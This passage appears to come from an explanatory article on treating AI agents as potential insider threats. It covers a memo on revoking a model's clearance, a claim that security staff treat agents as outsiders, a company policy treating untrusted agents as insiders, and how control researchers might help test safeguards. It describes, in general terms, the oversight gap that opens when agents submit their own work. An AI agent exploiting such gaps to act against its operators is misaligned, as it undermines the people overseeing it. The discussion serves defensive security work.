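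Deciding in advance is a good idea, because an agency that depends on a model will find it hard to be impartial after an incident. But the memo goes too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. When an agency revokes one analyst's clearance, the rest of the office can keep working. Revoking a model's clearance stops every agent built on that model, perhaps in the middle of an operation, so the memo's protocols would need to include a replacement. Early help for troubled employees also has no obvious equivalent, because models don't have personal problems, such as debt or divorce, that a manager could notice.

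### Security staff who expect outsiders

Shlegeris reported in a 2025 post that security staff at AI companies expect agents to behave like outsiders. If he is right, even practitioners who know how to handle insiders may not think to apply that knowledge to agents.

Another commenter's experience may help explain this. At the companies they had seen, an employee gave a coding agent a task, reviewed the result and submitted it under the usual rules. The employee remained responsible for the code, so the security team had no new insider to worry about. This reasoning fails once agents submit their own work or it becomes unclear which employee they are working for.

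The complaint is also out of date for at least one company. In June 2026, Shah and Flynn announced that Google DeepMind treats untrusted agents as potential insider threats, and they thanked Shlegeris, among others. Flynn told Kahn that a significant part of the plan was already in place. A company that publishes such a plan is probably ahead of most others, so security staff elsewhere may not have changed their minds.

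In return, control researchers may be able to help insider-threat teams judge whether their safeguards are good enough. In Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris says he knows of no systematic way the insider-threat field does this. He thinks organisations rely mostly on improvised checklists, common sense and a little red-teaming. Control researchers spend much of their time on this question, and a bank's insider-threat team might talk more freely to researchers who could help answer it.
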